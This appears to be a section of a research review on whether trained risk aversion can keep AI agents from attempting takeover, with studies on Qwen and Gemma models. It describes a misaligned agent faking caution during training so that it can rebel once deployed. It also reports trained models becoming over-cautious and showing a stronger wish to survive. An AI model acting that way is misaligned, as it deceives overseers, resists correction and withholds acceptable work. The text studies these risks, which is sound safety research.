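The most serious objection is that developers can train an agent only on gambles whose losses they can tolerate, while the safeguard has to work when the agent could take over the world. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that ordinary training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty already makes them more risk-averse in economic tasks. A 10 per cent rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2 to 8 per cent.

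Such caution may not extend to very large prizes. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested Qwen3-8B on hypothetical gambles with astronomical stakes. An agent with α = 0.01 would choose the option they call "Cooperate". Before any special training, the model chose it about 2 per cent of the time.

They then trained the model on low-stakes gambles in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning on worked answers raised the rate to about 70 per cent, as did a version that included questions with tied options. Training on pairs of better and worse answers gave 52 per cent, and adding a "risk aversion" direction to the model's internal activity gave 39 per cent. The conference abstract of the same study gives slightly lower figures of 65, 67 and 46 per cent for the first three methods, and describes the last as performing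 poorly on Qwen.

The stakes in the test were up to 98 orders of magnitude larger than in training. If the model has learned the intended utility function, this difference matters less than its size suggests, because at θ = $100 a gain of $1,000 already gives a utility of 0.99995, and larger prizes hardly change the right answer. But a model that still takes the risky option three times in ten has not learned the function reliably. Zhang and colleagues conclude that risk aversion does not yet carry over consistently enough to serve as a failsafe.

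### Training a cautious character

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach risk aversion as part of a model's character instead of through examples of gambles. Thornley co-authored both this study and the one by Zhang and colleagues, so the evidence so far comes largely from people connected with the proposal.

Dhoot and colleagues wrote twelve "constitutions", each with 8 to 13 short statements in which the model describes itself as risk-averse about its own resources, with α = 0.01. One copy of the model had a constitution in its prompt and acted as the teacher. A second copy, without the constitution, wrote responses to 960 open-ended situations, such as whether to leave a secure job for better pay. Training moved the second copy's word probabilities towards the teacher's. None of the situations looked like the benchmark's lists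 of options with numerical odds. For comparison, they also trained models directly on low-stakes benchmark questions, using three methods from the earlier study.

The table gives the percentage of benchmark questions on which each model picked the option that is best at α = 0.01, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes.

| Model | Before training | Character training: average | Character training: best | Same constitution as the best, in the prompt | Best method trained on the benchmark |
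|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44 | 49 | 54 | 85 | 69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 | 32 | 39 | 86 | 43 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10 | 77 | 86 | 87 | 66 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14 | 69 | 91 | 88 | 89 |

All four models could play the cautious character when it was in the prompt, but only the Gemma models learned to play it well without the prompt. Plain statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better than step-by-step procedures on every model, and worked examples usually made the results worse. The figures for the best constitution are probably a little too high because Dhoot and colleagues selected it using the same questions on which they report results, another case of the optimizer's curse. The averages are more reliable.

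At astronomical stakes, the best Gemma-4-31B model picked the cautious option 96.5 per cent of the time. This is impressive for a model that never saw the format in training, but a takeover needs to succeed only once. If each opportunity carried an independent 3.5 per cent chance of a risky choice, the agent would have only about a 50 per cent chance of making no risky choices in twenty opportunities. If it picked the cautious option 70 per cent of the time, it would have the same chance over just two opportunities.

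High scores on these questions also don't show that a model has learned the right amount of caution. In one medium-stakes question, the model has $70,000 and chooses between a 14 per cent chance of losing it all, with $28,000 otherwise, and a 22 per cent chance of losing it all, with $890,000 otherwise. At α = 0.01, the possible loss outweighs everything else, so a model can answer correctly by picking the option with the smaller chance of losing everything.

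Dhoot and colleagues tested for this by changing the format. The best Gemma-4-31B model made the right choice every time when the decision was part of a larger piece of work, when it had to act through a software tool, and when words such as "likely" replaced the odds. But it was far too cautious in other tests. When it could divide a budget freely, it was too cautious in all 64 cases. Its median stake in the gamble was zero, while the median best stake was 13 per cent of the budget. It also refused all 64 gambles that were just good enough to accept, and its score on a separate benchmark for excessive caution fell from 82 to 62 per cent. Such an agent might well prefer a nearly certain theft of $10 to an uncertain wage.

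The Qwen models showed the opposite pattern. Qwen3.8-27B chose correctly on 39 per cent of the benchmark questions but on 95 per cent of the questions in four changed formats. The best method trained on the benchmark reached 50 per cent in those formats. A fixed preference about money should not depend this much on the question's format. This dependence makes it hard to predict what either family of models would do with a real opportunity to seize power, which would not look like any of these formats.

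### Side effects

Character training had little effect on general knowledge, but it made all four models more likely to choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later. The average rate of this choice rose from 55 to 68 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B, from 33 to 72 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B, from 25 to 43 per cent for Gemma-4-12B and from 7 to 26 per cent for Gemma-4-31B. Training Qwen3.8-27B on an unrelated character, the friendly keeper of a mineral museum, raised its rate to 53 per cent, so about half of that model's increase may have nothing to do with caution.

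An impatient agent would have to be paid more to cooperate, especially on safety research that a developer can judge only years later. If the agent discounted the future at 50 per cent a year instead of 10, the payment after five years would have to be about $3,000 instead of $633.

Three of the four models showed a stronger wish to survive when made cautious, as the off-switch example might suggest. On a standard set of questions about this, the average score rose from 48 to 64 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B and by smaller amounts for two other models, but fell from 79 to 73 per cent for Gemma-4-31B. A constitution that described the model as risk-neutral led to higher scores than the risk-averse average on all four models, so caution is probably not the cause of the increases.

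### Would a misaligned agent learn the trait?

Zhang et al. and Dhoot et al. started with ordinary models and used hypothetical money. Neither group first gave a model a wrong goal that would make takeover attractive. A capable agent with such a goal could choose cautiously throughout training because this is the best way to reach deployment, where it could rebel.

Thornley and MacAskill accept that an ambitious agent could do this. They hope to instil caution before an agent understands its situation well enough to pretend. They note that other researchers needed only 32 training examples to make GPT-4o choose cautiously and describe itself as cautious. They also argue that risk aversion is a broader target than obedience, because the safeguard works whether an agent ends up wanting paperclips, staples or pens, as long as it is cautious about the money that buys them.

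They would also build the trait into ordinary reinforcement learning by paying the agent during training. The trainer sets each payment so that the agent's exponential utility rises in proportion to its reward, and lets the agent see how much it has earned. Actions that raise the expected reward then also raise the expected utility of the agent's wealth. This rewards the right degree of caution even when nobody knows the probabilities, as long as the reward can take more than two values.

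The scheme makes it easy to reward cautious behaviour accurately. But a correct reward can still produce an agent with a different goal, as happened in CoinRun. An agent that only seeks reward would earn the same reward in training as one that is cautious about money.
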